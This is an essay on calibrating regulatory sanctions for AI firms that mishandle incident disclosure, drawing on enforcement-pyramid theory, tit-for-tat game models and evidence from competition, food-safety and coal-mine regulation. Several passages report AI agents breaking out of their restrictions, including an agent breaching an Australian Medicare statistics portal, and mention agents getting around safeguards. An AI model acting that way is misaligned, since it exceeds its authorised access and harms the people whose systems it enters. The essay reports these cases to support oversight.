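# How regulators should calibrate sanctions when AI firms mishandle incident disclosure

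## Incident reporting duties and the enforcement pyramid

AI incident disclosure means telling a regulator, an affected party or the public that an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside its limits. For most of the industry's short history, developers chose when and how to disclose incidents. The European Union and a few American states have since passed laws under which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, must report certain incidents promptly or face a penalty. For decades before these laws, scholars of regulation studied how large a penalty should be, how fast a regulator should move towards it and when the regulator should relent.

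Regulators learn about most incidents from the firms they might punish. A harsh response to one report can discourage firms from reporting the next incident, while a mild one can encourage delay, because a firm that faces no penalty for waiting will wait until its lawyers are comfortable. Suppose a firm that cares only about money expects a $1 million fine if it reports an incident, and thinks an unreported incident has a one in five chance of coming to light some other way. Reporting is cheaper only if the fine for a hidden incident exceeds $5 million. Doubling the fine for reported incidents doubles that threshold to $10 million. The regulator can't be sure where the threshold is, because nobody outside the firm knows whether the chance is one in five.

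*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) describes a fisheries quota system in England that relied heavily on crews to report their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and government auditors thought it impossible to work out how many breaches went undetected, so the department could hardly tell whether its enforcement was working. An AI regulator should expect the same problem. If incident reports fall by half in the year after a large fine, the regulator will not be able to tell from the count alone whether AI systems have become safer or firms are disclosing fewer of their incidents.

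### What an incident report is for

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They distinguish two purposes. Safety learning means that engineers and officials study what went wrong so that it does not happen again. Accountability means holding someone responsible through corrective orders or penalties. Systems that serve both are rare, because the two purposes usually call for opposite designs. People who expect a candid report to lead to a fine will write a less candid one, or none. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for the two purposes. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office both receives incident reports from providers of general-purpose models and enforces the EU AI Act against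 them.

Wei and Heim count both harm events and near misses as incidents, where a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are valuable for learning because they expose a weakness before anyone is hurt. They are also the easiest incidents to keep quiet about because no victim exists to complain.

Employees, users and victims can report incidents as well as companies. Research that Wei and Heim cite estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator. Most of those reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% and added detail to another 7%. A second channel like this raises the detection probability, which is the chance that an incident comes to light even if the firm doesn't report it. That makes silence riskier for the firm without raising any fine. But when an AI agent misbehaves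 on its developer's own servers, there may be no outside witness to report it.

Legal duties to report AI incidents are new and narrow. In July 2025 Wei and Heim found reporting mandates for general-purpose AI in only two jurisdictions, China and the EU. California has since joined them, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) judge that none of the year's incidents in which an AI agent broke out of its restrictions clearly met the definition these three states use.

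### Five kinds of disclosure failure

An incident and a disclosure failure are separate events, often with different people at fault. The incident is what the AI system did, while the disclosure failure is what the firm did or failed to do once it knew, or should have known, about the incident. A firm can be nearly blameless for an incident but badly at fault for hiding it, and a careless developer can report a disaster promptly and completely. A regulator that sets a single penalty covering both the incident and its disclosure gives the careless developer little credit for reporting.

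Disclosure failures themselves differ in what the firm knew and what it did with the knowledge:

- Honest lateness. The firm means to report and does so, but after the deadline, perhaps because it wanted to finish its own investigation first.
- A misdirected or incomplete report. The firm tells somebody something, but the right official does not get it, or gets it without the facts needed to act.
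- Failure to look. The firm keeps no useful logs, or employs nobody to read them, and so has nothing to report.
- Concealment. The firm knows about the incident and decides to keep it from the people it should tell.
- False statement. The firm tells the regulator something it knows to be untrue.

One incident can involve more than one disclosure failure. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached an Australian Medicare statistics portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then, as Fischer and Presta recount, wrote to a general public inbox.

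Failure to look for incidents is the hardest of the five failures to place on the pyramid, because it may be the result of muddle or a firm's shrewdest choice. If the law punishes only firms that knew of an incident and kept quiet, ignorance is a complete defence, so a reporting duty without a duty to monitor encourages firms not to look. If a late report carries the same penalty as a concealed incident, a firm that has already missed the deadline has no reason left to come forward.

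At first, the regulator usually cannot tell whether a firm was confused or acted deliberately, because a report that arrives three weeks late looks much the same in either case. The regulator therefore needs a way to respond before it knows the cause.

### The six levels

Responsive regulation is the theory that a regulator should match its response to the firm's conduct, starting with persuasion and escalating if that fails. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, offered it as a way out of a long quarrel between people who thought that firms obey only under threat and people who thought that gentle persuasion works. Ian Ayres is a lawyer and economist, John Braithwaite a criminologist. They arranged the regulator's options as an enforcement pyramid, in which the width of each level stands for the share of cases that should end there. Their example, which they thought might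 suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes, has six levels. For a disclosure failure they might look like this, from the base up:

1. Persuasion. An official calls the firm, explains what the report lacks and agrees a date for the rest.
2. A warning letter. The regulator puts the failure on record and spells out what will follow if the firm does not correct it.
3. A civil penalty, meaning a fine without a criminal case.
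4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Temporary shutdown, or suspension of the firm's licence, until it can show that its reporting works.
6. Permanent loss of the licence.

Few AI laws license developers, so the top two levels would need a substitute, such as an order to withdraw a model from the market. This is compatible with Ayres and Braithwaite's view, because they cared more about the pyramid's shape than its particular sanctions, which they expected to differ by field.

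The regulator starts at the bottom of the pyramid, moves up if the firm does not respond, and moves back down when the firm reforms. This is a version of tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then repeating the other side's last move. Moving back down can be difficult because, as Baldwin and Black point out, a punitive step can damage the working relationship that the gentler steps depend on.

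### Why most cases should end at the base

Ayres and Braithwaite object to routine prosecution partly because it takes up inspectors' time. They argue that a mining inspectorate that prefers to prosecute will spend more time in court than in mines. They also argue from what motivates managers. Braithwaite had spent years interviewing executives and watching inspections in coal mining, pharmaceuticals and nursing homes, and had met managers who spent heavily to comply even where the inspectorate never prosecuted anyone. Such managers take a threat as an insult and resist. Ayres and Braithwaite also cite psychological experiments in which heavy-handed rewards and punishments made people less willing to do the right thing unprompted. Much of that work studied children and college students rather than company lawyers, so the fieldwork deserves more weight.

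For incident disclosure, the most important reason to start with persuasion is that it gets regulators more information. Inspectors who arrive as friendly persuaders pick up tips they can use to be tough elsewhere, while those who act like police officers learn little. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director take the inspector aside to point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix. But informants also talk because they fear punishment and think those who cooperate are least likely to be punished. An inspectorate that never punished anyone would remove that incentive. The argument therefore supports a regulator that holds back at first, not one that is always lenient.

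Ayres and Braithwaite also say that regulators have to rely on persuasion when an industry changes faster than officials can write detailed rules. That description fits AI well. Lawyers already disagree about which events the reporting laws cover, and a heavy fine for misreading an unclear definition would teach firms very little.

### Why the top has to be credible

Some firms will take advantage of a regulator that can only persuade. Chester Bowles, who ran American price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey as long as the threat to the 5% was believable. Those figures are one administrator's impression, but the reasoning carries over, because much of the value of a severe sanction lies in its effect on firms that never receive it. Braithwaite similarly argues in *Responsive regulation*,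 a short later summary, that signalling the regulator's ability to escalate up the pyramid gives firms a motive to solve problems cooperatively at the base.

An enforcement pyramid needs enough intermediate sanctions as well as a severe maximum penalty. An agency whose only serious sanction is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate the point with five offences of rising seriousness and a law that provides only two punishments. These suit the third and fourth offences but are too harsh for the public to accept for the two lightest and too weak for the gravest, so a firm can benefit from offending at either end of the scale. A disclosure law has the same defect if its only sanction is a large fine, or if a single modest fine must cover both clerical errors and deliberate lies.

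Escalating sanctions also address delay. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin's model of bargaining between firms and regulators, which found that even a firm that would gain by complying may do better to hold out, because it postpones the expense and may win concessions. Holding out stops being worthwhile only if the penalty rises in the meantime. This favours a penalty that grows with each missed deadline, rather than a fixed sum at the end, for a firm that is slow to disclose the facts of an incident.

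In their view, the worst arrangement is frequent small fines with no serious penalty to back them up. They accuse the US workplace safety agency of this, saying its inspectors annoyed firms enough to lose their cooperation without changing their behaviour.

In 1992 there was little evidence that holding severe sanctions in reserve makes firms comply. A study of 96 Australian regulatory agencies had found a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, as the theory predicts. But the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals, and an agency that never uses its powers may simply be timid. Ayres and Braithwaite said the idea needed testing. Baldwin and Black add that many regulators lack a workable pyramid of sanctions. Legislators leave out the middle steps, courts set fines too low to deter a calculating offender, or the top sanction is so drastic that nobody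 expects it to be used.

### When to start higher

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, argues that regulators should try dialogue first unless they have compelling reasons not to, even when a nuclear plant's operator flouts its safety obligations and puts thousands of lives at risk. Baldwin and Black are readier to make exceptions. They argue that escalating one step at a time may not be feasible when the risk is catastrophic, and that starting with advice wastes money when most offenders do not respond to it.

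For disclosure failures, the disagreement is smaller than it seems, because a regulator can treat the danger separately from the failure to report it. If an AI system is still causing harm, officials need the power to demand the facts or halt the system that day. Using that power protects people and need not punish anyone, and the penalty for late disclosure can still start low. If a firm knowingly makes a false statement, however, the regulator has good reason to begin with a penalty, because persuasion depends on being able to believe what the firm says.

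Ayres and Braithwaite concede another exception, for a firm that deals with the regulator only once. Such a firm has no future relationship to protect and will cheat if it benefits from cheating. Frontier developers are few and will meet the same officials repeatedly, so the exception should rarely apply to them.

A more troubling objection is that responsive regulation is unfair. Baldwin and Black report legal scholar Karen Yeung's criticism that it ties the sanction to the firm's cooperation rather than to the harm. A firm that injures many people but cooperates gets a light sanction, while one that argues about a trivial breach faces escalating sanctions. The criticism is right about a regulator that uses a single pyramid for everything, but it is much weaker if the penalty for the incident depends on the harm and cooperation affects only the penalty for the disclosure failure. Published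 guidelines would also help, though Baldwin and Black warn that they can become costly bureaucracy.

### Three pictures of the offending firm

Robert Kagan and John Scholz, whose 1984 typology Baldwin and Black discuss, used interviews with American agencies and companies to describe three kinds of firm that break the law. The amoral calculator breaks it when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, so regulators should deter it. The political citizen is generally willing to obey but refuses rules it thinks unreasonable. Regulators should negotiate with it by explaining the rule, listening, and changing the rule if the firm has a point. The incompetent organisation intends to comply but cannot, and regulators should teach it how.

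The wrong response makes matters worse. A fine hardens a political citizen's resistance, and friendly advice leads a calculating firm to expect nothing harsher. In disclosure cases, sending a report to the wrong office suggests incompetence, insisting that the event fell outside the legal definition suggests a political citizen, and concealment suggests calculation. A firm that failed to look for incidents could be any of the three types.

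A regulator should treat these diagnoses as tentative. Baldwin and Black note that later research cast doubt on whether the three reasons are distinct. They may overlap because, as Ayres and Braithwaite point out, the same company can seem unscrupulous one month and responsible the next, depending on which people are involved, and a single manager may care about both profit and doing right. How a firm answers the first polite request is better evidence than any label officials give it beforehand. Since making that request also takes little effort, there is a practical case for starting at the base of the pyramid.

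Theorists disagree about how regulators should respond to incompetent firms. Kagan and Scholz would teach the firm, and Ayres and Braithwaite would press it to take advice from consultants. Braithwaite later put incompetent actors at the top of the pyramid, arguing that a fine will not give a nuclear plant manager the engineering knowledge he or she lacks. The right response probably depends on the level of danger. A developer that does not know which office to notify needs to be taught, but one that cannot tell what its agents are doing on other people's computers may have to stop running them until it can.

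AI reporting duties are too new, and have led to too few penalties, to show how developers respond to different sanctions. Competition authorities, mine inspectors, nursing-home inspectors and pollution agencies have dealt with reluctant firms for decades, and researchers have studied the results, so the evidence has to come from those fields first.

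## Tit-for-tat enforcement: the model and a test on Australian businesses

The case for answering a firm in kind draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, used it to explain why so many firms don't take advantage of lenient inspectors. Civic duty is part of the reason, but Scholz showed that self-interest could also produce this behaviour, as long as the firm and the regulator keep dealing with each other and the regulator responds in the right way.

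### The enforcement game

In each round of the game the firm complies with the law or evades it, and the regulator enforces flexibly or strictly. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over. A flexible regulator overlooks trivial breaches and accepts cheaper ways of reaching the law's goal. A strict one enforces every rule to the letter and seeks penalties for every breach. The firm's results might look like this, with higher numbers better for the firm:

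| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 5 | 1 |

In incident disclosure, a developer gets a payoff of 5 if it hides an incident from a trusting regulator, and 0 if it reports frankly and the regulator then quotes its report in a penalty notice. Mutual cooperation is worth 3. If the developer's lawyers contest every request and the regulator treats every report as suspect, the developer gets 1.

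These numbers are only for illustration. Scholz used dollars and took two of the four figures from rough estimates of real pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the local agency agreed on production changes that cut hydrocarbon emissions by about 100 tons, more than the legally required scrubber would have, for perhaps $2 million a year. In another, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. It probably paid more than $3 million a year and removed at most 75 tons.

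Although both sides gain from cooperating, each has a reason not to. If the regulator is flexible, the firm gets 5 by evading and 3 by complying. If the regulator is strict, the firm gets 1 by evading and 0 by complying, so it does better by evading in either case. The regulator is similarly tempted, because it gets the most pollution control by being strict with a firm that has already cooperated. If the two expect to meet only once, the firm will therefore evade and the regulator will be strict.

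Regulators are most tempted to abandon cooperation after a disaster. Scholz observes that agencies under public pressure to show results are likely to crack down on every firm, including those with a good record. A developer deciding whether to report a near miss has to guess how the regulator will use that report after a disaster at another firm.

### How patient the firm has to be

Repeated meetings change the firm's calculation. Suppose the regulator plays tit-for-tat, with flexible enforcement as its cooperative move. The firm's discount factor, d, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of one point received next round. A firm that always complies gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − d) today. It has two tempting alternatives:

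- Evade for good. The firm gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when d is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 1/2.
- Evade every other round. The firm gets 5, then 0 while it complies under strict enforcement to win back the regulator's trust, then 5 again. This is worth 5/(1 − d²). Complying is at least as good when d is at least (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or 2/3.

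Robert Axelrod, whose computer tournaments made tit-for-tat famous, proved that if neither of these plans beats steady compliance, no other plan does. The threshold for cooperation is therefore the larger of the two figures, 2/3.

Scholz estimated that an industrial company paying 20% a year for its capital has a discount factor of about 0.8, which is above the threshold if rounds are yearly. But the discount factor also depends on how likely the firm thinks another round is. If a developer expects a one in four chance each year that the legislature will repeal a reporting law, its discount factor falls to 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, which is below the threshold. Firms will therefore cooperate less when they doubt a law will survive, however well the regulator plays tit-for-tat.

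A company close to bankruptcy also cares little about its standing with an inspector in three years' time. In separate work with Syng Rhee, Scholz found that firms falling behind their peers were the most likely to break the law. A regulator of frontier developers might therefore pay closer attention to those losing ground to competitors.

### Slow discovery weakens the threat

In the model so far, the regulator learns of any evasion by the end of the round, but a hidden AI incident could take much longer to discover. If a firm evades in every round and goes undetected for k rounds, it gets 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in each round after that. Complying is then better only if d^k is at least 1/2. For k = 3, d has to be at least about 0.79.

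A firm that alternates between evasion and compliance is harder to deter. Scholz treats slow discovery as a longer round, so a firm that cheated unnoticed for three years also spends three years under strict enforcement. On that assumption, d^k has to be at least 2/3 to deter this pattern.

| Rounds before discovery | Discount factor that deters lasting evasion | Discount factor that deters evasion by turns |
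|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

With yearly rounds and the same penalties in each case, a firm with a discount factor of 0.8 will comply if the regulator discovers evasion within a year. If discovery takes two years, the firm does better to alternate between evading and complying. If it takes four, even evading permanently is better for the firm than complying.

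How long the strict treatment lasts also matters. Suppose the regulator takes two years to discover a concealment, then becomes flexible again after one year of good behaviour. The firm gains 2 points in each of those two years and loses 3 in the strict year, so concealment leaves it better off no matter how patient it is. Ordinary tit-for-tat, which forgives at the first sign of reform, has this weakness whenever discovery is slow. The regulator can correct it by making the sanction larger the longer the incident stayed hidden.

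Regulators discover evasion sooner if they see firms often. Scholz cites figures for the early 1980s from Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), known for strictness, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites. California's milk and dairy division, reputed to be more cooperative, had one for every 63. An AI regulator has only a few frontier developers to watch, so its ratio should be closer to the dairy division's. But a visiting inspector would find it harder to spot an incident on a developer's own servers than a dirty milk tank.

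A regulator that can't discover evasion sooner could instead make the penalty for it ruinous. One way is a trigger strategy, in which the regulator never again cooperates with a firm whose record of breaches passes some limit. This deters occasional cheating better than tit-for-tat does. Scholz objects that a blacklisted firm gains nothing by improving, because it stays on the list forever. A blacklisted AI developer would therefore have no reason to report its next incident.

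### Cooperative firms need better treatment

A regulator can also make cooperation worthwhile for less patient firms. In Scholz's example, a hypothetical firm regulated by OSHA needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to cooperate. The threshold falls to 0.23 if the agency lets cooperative firms meet the law's goal by cheaper methods that save them 10% of their costs. For AI incidents, the equivalent might be to accept a short preliminary report in the developer's own format instead of requiring a complete investigation by the deadline.

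Lower penalties for cooperative firms work almost as well. In the same example, an evasive firm under strict enforcement expects to pay $1,000 in sanctions. Complying reduces that by $150, and flexible enforcement reduces it by another $450. These reductions lower the threshold to 0.24.

The $1,000 does not affect the threshold. If the agency doubles it but leaves the two reductions unchanged, every firm is worse off by the same amount and none has a stronger reason to cooperate. In this model, a firm's incentive depends on the difference between how the regulator treats cooperative and evasive firms. A legislature that raises penalties equally for firms that report and firms that hide therefore gets no more cooperation.

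Closer supervision can even do harm if the agency gets better at finding faults in cooperative firms but no better at catching evasive ones, because cooperating then becomes more burdensome. In Scholz's example, this raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.92, a level few firms would meet. An AI regulator would make this mistake if it searched voluntary reports for extra violations while learning nothing about developers that file no reports.

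### How a misunderstanding turns into a feud

Tit-for-tat works only if the regulator knows what the firm did. Suppose a developer files an honest report three weeks late and the regulator mistakes the delay for concealment. If both sides play tit-for-tat, the regulator is strict in the next round, while the firm, which thinks it has been cooperating, complies. In the round after that, the firm responds to the strictness by evading, while the regulator, having seen the firm comply, is flexible again. The regulator then responds to the evasion with strictness, and the pattern repeats indefinitely. The firm's payoff alternates between 0 and 5, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get if both sides cooperated. A second misunderstanding can leave the regulator permanently strict and the firm permanently evasive.

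One remedy is a generous version of tit-for-tat, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992) studied in *Tit for tat in heterogeneous populations*. A generous regulator leaves some apparent evasions unpunished. Sooner or later it does this during a cycle of retaliation, the firm cooperates in return, and the cycle ends.

A regulator that forgives too often encourages firms to cheat. With the payoffs above, a firm that evades once gains 2 points, and loses 3 in the next round if the regulator retaliates. If the firm is almost perfectly patient, the regulator can forgive up to one evasion in three before cheating starts to pay. If the firm's discount factor is 0.8, the limit is one in six. The regulator can forgive more often if it discovers evasions sooner. If discovery takes two years at the same discount factor, it can't forgive any, because even certain retaliation is too weak to deter the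 firm.

A public authority can't reasonably forgive at random, as the mathematical strategy does. If it allowed a fixed number of late reports, such as one a year without penalty, firms would know when they could safely be late. It makes more sense to forgive a firm that provides evidence a concealing firm would find hard to produce, such as internal messages showing that staff were preparing the report all along.

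The other remedy is contrition. A contrite player who breaks cooperation by accident accepts the other side's retaliation without hitting back. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared strategies in games where moves sometimes went wrong by chance. Generosity did well against players who had not adapted to such accidents, but contrition was even better at restoring cooperation quickly with players who had, and it didn't expose the contrite player to exploitation. A contrite developer would admit that it missed the deadline, accept the warning and file its next report on time. A contrite regulator that found it had misjudged a firm would withdraw the penalty and accept a hostile response without retaliating.

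Contrition requires both sides to agree on who made the mistake. If the regulator believes the firm hid an incident and the firm believes it reported in good faith, each will wait for the other to apologise. So before imposing a penalty, a regulator should let the firm show when its staff learned of the incident and whom they told. If the facts remain in dispute, generosity is more useful than contrition.

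### The test on Australian businesses

Real managers may not reason like the players in these games. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker tested the theory on businesses that had dealt with the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). Their data came from a questionnaire that 999 large firms returned between mid-2004 and mid-2005, though that total includes firms the ACCC had never investigated.

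Nielsen and Parker measured how firms perceived the regulator's reactions and counter-reactions during an investigation. They tested tit-for-tat alongside a version of responsive regulation that borrows from restorative justice, an approach to crime that aims to repair harm through dialogue with the offender.

The study of Australian businesses found little evidence that regulators used tit-for-tat. Where they did, a small amount of evidence suggested that it improved firms' behaviour, as the theory predicts, but it did not improve their attitudes. There was clearer evidence that restorative treatment improved attitudes, but none that it improved behaviour.

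The survey supports tit-for-tat only weakly, but it doesn't refute it. If few firms experienced the strategy, the survey can't show the effects of a regulator using it consistently. The answers also record what firms thought had happened, and a firm that already respected competition law may have been more likely to see an investigator as fair.

Both results matter to an AI regulator. When firms behave better, the regulator gets the reports it already knows to ask for. Attitudes probably matter more for incidents that only the developer knows about and could keep quiet at little risk. To get both kinds of report, a regulator would have to combine firmness with respectful treatment.

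*The Fels Effect* (Parker and Nielsen 2011) used the same survey to ask whether firms could see a regulator as both tough and fair. The title refers to Allan Fels, who chaired the ACCC from 1995 to 2003 and publicised its cases aggressively. Fels argued that publicity frightened potential offenders and protected the agency from private lobbying. Business lawyers complained of trial by media. One told Parker that the ACCC had deterred compliance by suing a company over a minor breach, mainly to make an example of it, and that a firm with a compliance system might have earned some leniency.

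The firms fell into three groups: those that saw the ACCC as threatening, those that saw it as unthreatening, and a minority that saw it as both strong and fair. Seeing the regulator as a threat had some influence on how firms managed compliance. Firms that saw it as both strong and fair managed compliance better and had better attitudes. Parker and Nielsen take this as support for responsive regulation, but add that a firm's resources and management style probably explain more than its opinion of the regulator. Even skilful enforcement may therefore make only a modest difference.

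### Workplace safety in the United States

The Australian survey relied on firms' own accounts of their attitudes and conduct. Scholz (1991), in *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness*, examined a more concrete outcome, workplace injury rates. Scholz used state-level data on OSHA enforcement and found that cooperation made enforcement more effective at reducing injuries.

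Penalties still mattered. Scholz and Gray, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, followed plants from 1979 to 1985 and estimated that a 10% increase in inspections with penalties would reduce accidents by 2%. The likelihood of a penalty and its size had different effects, although the simplest deterrence theory treats them as interchangeable. Together, the two studies fit the 1984 model fairly well, since it relies on both cooperation and penalties.

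The 1991 study also found that the groups that stood to benefit from workplace safety policy opposed and sabotaged the cooperative approach, even though it made enforcement more effective. Scholz attributes this partly to the difficulty of controlling officials who have discretion. An outsider who sees an inspector overlook a violation can't easily tell whether the inspector is being sensible or has become too friendly with the firm.

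Political pressure from firms or campaigners can undermine tit-for-tat enforcement. In the 1984 model, if firms reward a lenient agency with enough political support, it will be lenient whatever they do, and they will evade. If campaigners threaten a flexible agency with lawsuits and bad publicity, it may become strict with everyone, which removes the firms' reason to cooperate. An AI regulator that quietly accepts a late report should expect suspicion from people worried about AI, and publishing its reasons would let them check whether the decision was justified.

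### When firms don't accept that they did wrong

The game treats a sanction as a cost, but firms also ask whether they deserve it. Parker (2006), in *The “Compliance” Trap*, studied the ACCC's campaign against cartels, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up markets. Parker argues that fines alone often fail to make firms committed to the law because they don't change managers' moral view of the conduct. A skilled regulator can add a moral judgment to the penalty by telling managers that what they did was wrong.

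The trap arises when that judgment lacks political support. Managers then see the regulator's condemnation as unfair or stigmatising, which reduces their compliance in the long run. Large companies also lobby politicians to weaken the agency. Most regulators in this position avoid the conflict by enforcing the law softly, and therefore ineffectively. Better enforcement technique can't solve this problem, because the missing support has to come from politicians.

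Gezelius (2019), in *Consequences of Tit-for-Tat Enforcement*, reaches a similar view from ethnographic studies and compliance theory. He argues that tit-for-tat is most likely to work where people morally support what the law requires, accept the legislature's authority, and agree with the law about who is to blame. He bases this hypothesis on earlier research and does not run a new test.

AI disclosure laws will probably meet these conditions in some cases but not others. Most people would blame a developer that knowingly concealed its agent's intrusion into someone else's computer, but fewer would blame one that missed a filing deadline for a near miss because its lawyers read the definition differently. A regulator that condemns both firms in the same terms risks the resentment that Parker describes, so it would do better to save moral condemnation for concealment and lies.

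Parker and Nielsen's later survey is some evidence against the pessimistic reading of the trap. Some large firms still regarded the ACCC as strong and fair soon after Fels left, even after years of angry public argument over its methods. But most did not, and a regulator with weaker political backing might do worse.

### Inspectors who disagree and firms that take offence

Peter Mascini and Eelco van Wijk doubt that inspectors can carry out the strategy. For *‘Vis ruikt nou eenmaal zo’* (2008), they observed 17 inspectors from the Dutch food authority on visits to 106 businesses. The title, which means roughly "fish just smells like that", is a restaurant owner's retort to a complaint about a smelly cold store.

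The inspectors disagreed about what a firm deserved. In a training exercise, 23 of them proposed 11 responses to a single case, ranging from two warnings to fines of more than €2,000. One team imposed fines in 86% of cases and the other in 26%. The teams also disagreed about whether Peking duck had to be refrigerated, and one Chinese restaurant owner greeted the inspector by asking which team he was from.

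A firm can't learn from tit-for-tat if the response depends on which inspector handles the case. Defenders of *Responsive Regulation* could fairly reply that this is a problem of training and supervision, and a regulator that oversees a few large developers could have a small group review every sanction. But the group may still find it hard to agree on how severe each measure is. *Responsive regulation and enforcement pyramid between theory and evidence*, a study of inspectors using an enforcement guideline, found that the proportionate weight of a measure varied by sector and was much harder to determine than the theory suggests.

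Inspectors also can't always use the response they think best. Some of the Dutch inspectors felt obliged to impose fines they expected to backfire, while others held back from fining because they thought the office reviewing fines would reject their evidence. *Civil Penalties and Responsive Regulation* (Welsh, 2009) found a similar gap between the theory and the Australian securities regulator's use of civil penalties.

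The most damaging finding for tit-for-tat is that firms tend to see inspectors as more coercive than the inspectors intend to be (Mascini and van Wijk, 2009, *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*). Many owners whom an inspector had treated kindly throughout a visit focused on the one warning or fine at the end. One snack-bar owner who had been chatting pleasantly began a tirade after being fined over a temperature limit.

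If a firm mistakes mild treatment for hostility and responds with hostility, a regulator that does the same will make the conflict worse. Mascini and van Wijk therefore ask whether inspectors should sometimes stay cooperative when a firm is hostile, in the hope that the firm will start to imitate them. They acknowledge that unwilling firms could abuse this restraint. Their suggestion is close to generous tit-for-tat and has the same limit, which is that how much a regulator can forgive depends on how quickly it discovers violations.

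They also cite experiments by Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick in which merely having a sanctioning system made people more calculating and less concerned with the common good. If that were true of firms generally, even penalties held in reserve would undermine cooperation at the base of the pyramid. The Australian evidence suggests otherwise, at least for some businesses, because attitudes improved when firms saw the regulator as both strong and fair.

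Mascini (2013) suggests in *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* that the pyramid appealed to officials because it gave theoretical support for the discretion they already wanted, and to scholars because it offered a practical way to improve regulation without reopening political arguments about capitalism. Those arguments were central to Ayres and Braithwaite's book, but later writers neglected them. This broader criticism concerns how people have used the theory more than the theory itself. It applies to AI disclosure if officials and developers focus on the right fine for a late report and leave developers to decide what counts as an incident.

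## Coal mines: prosecution, late reports and the loss of trust

John Braithwaite developed many of his ideas about enforcement by studying coal mining, before he and Ian Ayres wrote *Responsive Regulation*. He grew up in Ipswich, a Queensland coal town where 17 miners died in the Box Flat disaster of 1972. He had "expected one day to write an angry book about death in the mines" (quoted in Elias's 1984 review), but *To Punish or Persuade*, which he published in 1985, was calmer.

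Braithwaite studied 39 coal mine disasters and attributed them to companies breaking the law, rather than to human error or unstoppable forces of nature. This is an argument for punishment, because the companies had ignored rules that would have protected their workers. He also looked at coal companies with unusually good safety records, and found that they gave their safety staff real influence and held line managers answerable for accidents. Persuasion may be better suited to encouraging these practices, since a fine can penalise a missing roof support but can't easily give a safety director more say over production.

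Nobody holds an inquiry into a mine that broke the same rules and didn't explode, so inquiries can show that violations led to disasters but not how often violations do so.

Braithwaite wanted civil and criminal penalties for both individuals and companies, with stronger procedural safeguards for heavier penalties. He warned against routine fines that companies budget for as a cost per ton, like a royalty on production. An AI firm could treat a small fixed fine for late incident reports the same way.

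### Gretley and the turn to prosecution

The mines inspectorate in New South Wales relied almost entirely on persuasion, then switched abruptly to prosecution. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009) describe both periods in *Regulation and the Role of Trust*. In the seven years before 1996, 33 people died in the state's coal mines and the inspectorate prosecuted nobody. At the Baryulgil asbestos mine, where many workers died of asbestos disease, inspectors routinely warned managers of visits, so they could clean up and disguise the worst breaches.

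In 1996 four miners at the Gretley colliery broke through into old, flooded workings and drowned. The companies had relied on a government department's plans of the old workings, which were badly wrong. In 2004 a judge held that the companies should have checked the plans themselves, and convicted two companies, two mine managers and a surveyor. Under the law, the managers were guilty of the companies' offences unless they could prove they had taken proper care. In 2006 an appeal court overturned the surveyor's conviction because he had no part in managing either company, but the other convictions stood.

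Public sympathy for the miners and pressure from their union changed the inspectorate well before those verdicts. The government set up a separate Investigations Unit, staffed mostly by former police officers, and adopted a formal enforcement policy in 1999. By August 2008 the inspectorate had won 33 prosecutions under that policy, including some against managers whose fault was ordinary negligence rather than recklessness.

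### What companies stopped telling inspectors

Gunningham and Sinclair studied how this affected relations between inspectors and companies. They carried out 151 interviews at 13 mine sites belonging to three companies, with managers and workers in roughly equal numbers. They also interviewed 12 people at corporate level, 10 inspectors and eight union officials.

Inspectors recalled that managers used to answer questions openly and hand over documents without being asked, but had since become guarded. One inspector estimated that in 10 to 20% of cases managers refused to talk without a lawyer present. Another said he had to piece the story together and sometimes never reached the root cause. A corporate executive admitted that the company was reluctant to disclose everything. Companies had also begun to bring in lawyers at the start of an accident investigation, which had been highly unusual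 before Gretley.

Prosecutions also kept information from other mines. One company told a government review in 2005 that the lessons from a death took more than two years to reach the rest of the industry, because everyone facing trial kept quiet until it was over. Such a delay would be a serious problem for an AI regulator, because if one developer discovers that its agents can get around a common safeguard, other developers need to know within days.

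One interviewee complained that officials had started investigating near misses, in which nobody was badly hurt, and said this might stop people from reporting them freely. The study has no count of near misses before and after that change to test this prediction.

Inspectors became more cautious as well. Many stopped giving practical advice because a company might later use it as a defence in court. They put instructions in formal notices where they would once have talked a problem through. Several corporate managers said they now struggled to fill jobs that carried personal legal responsibility for safety, and could name people who had turned those jobs down.

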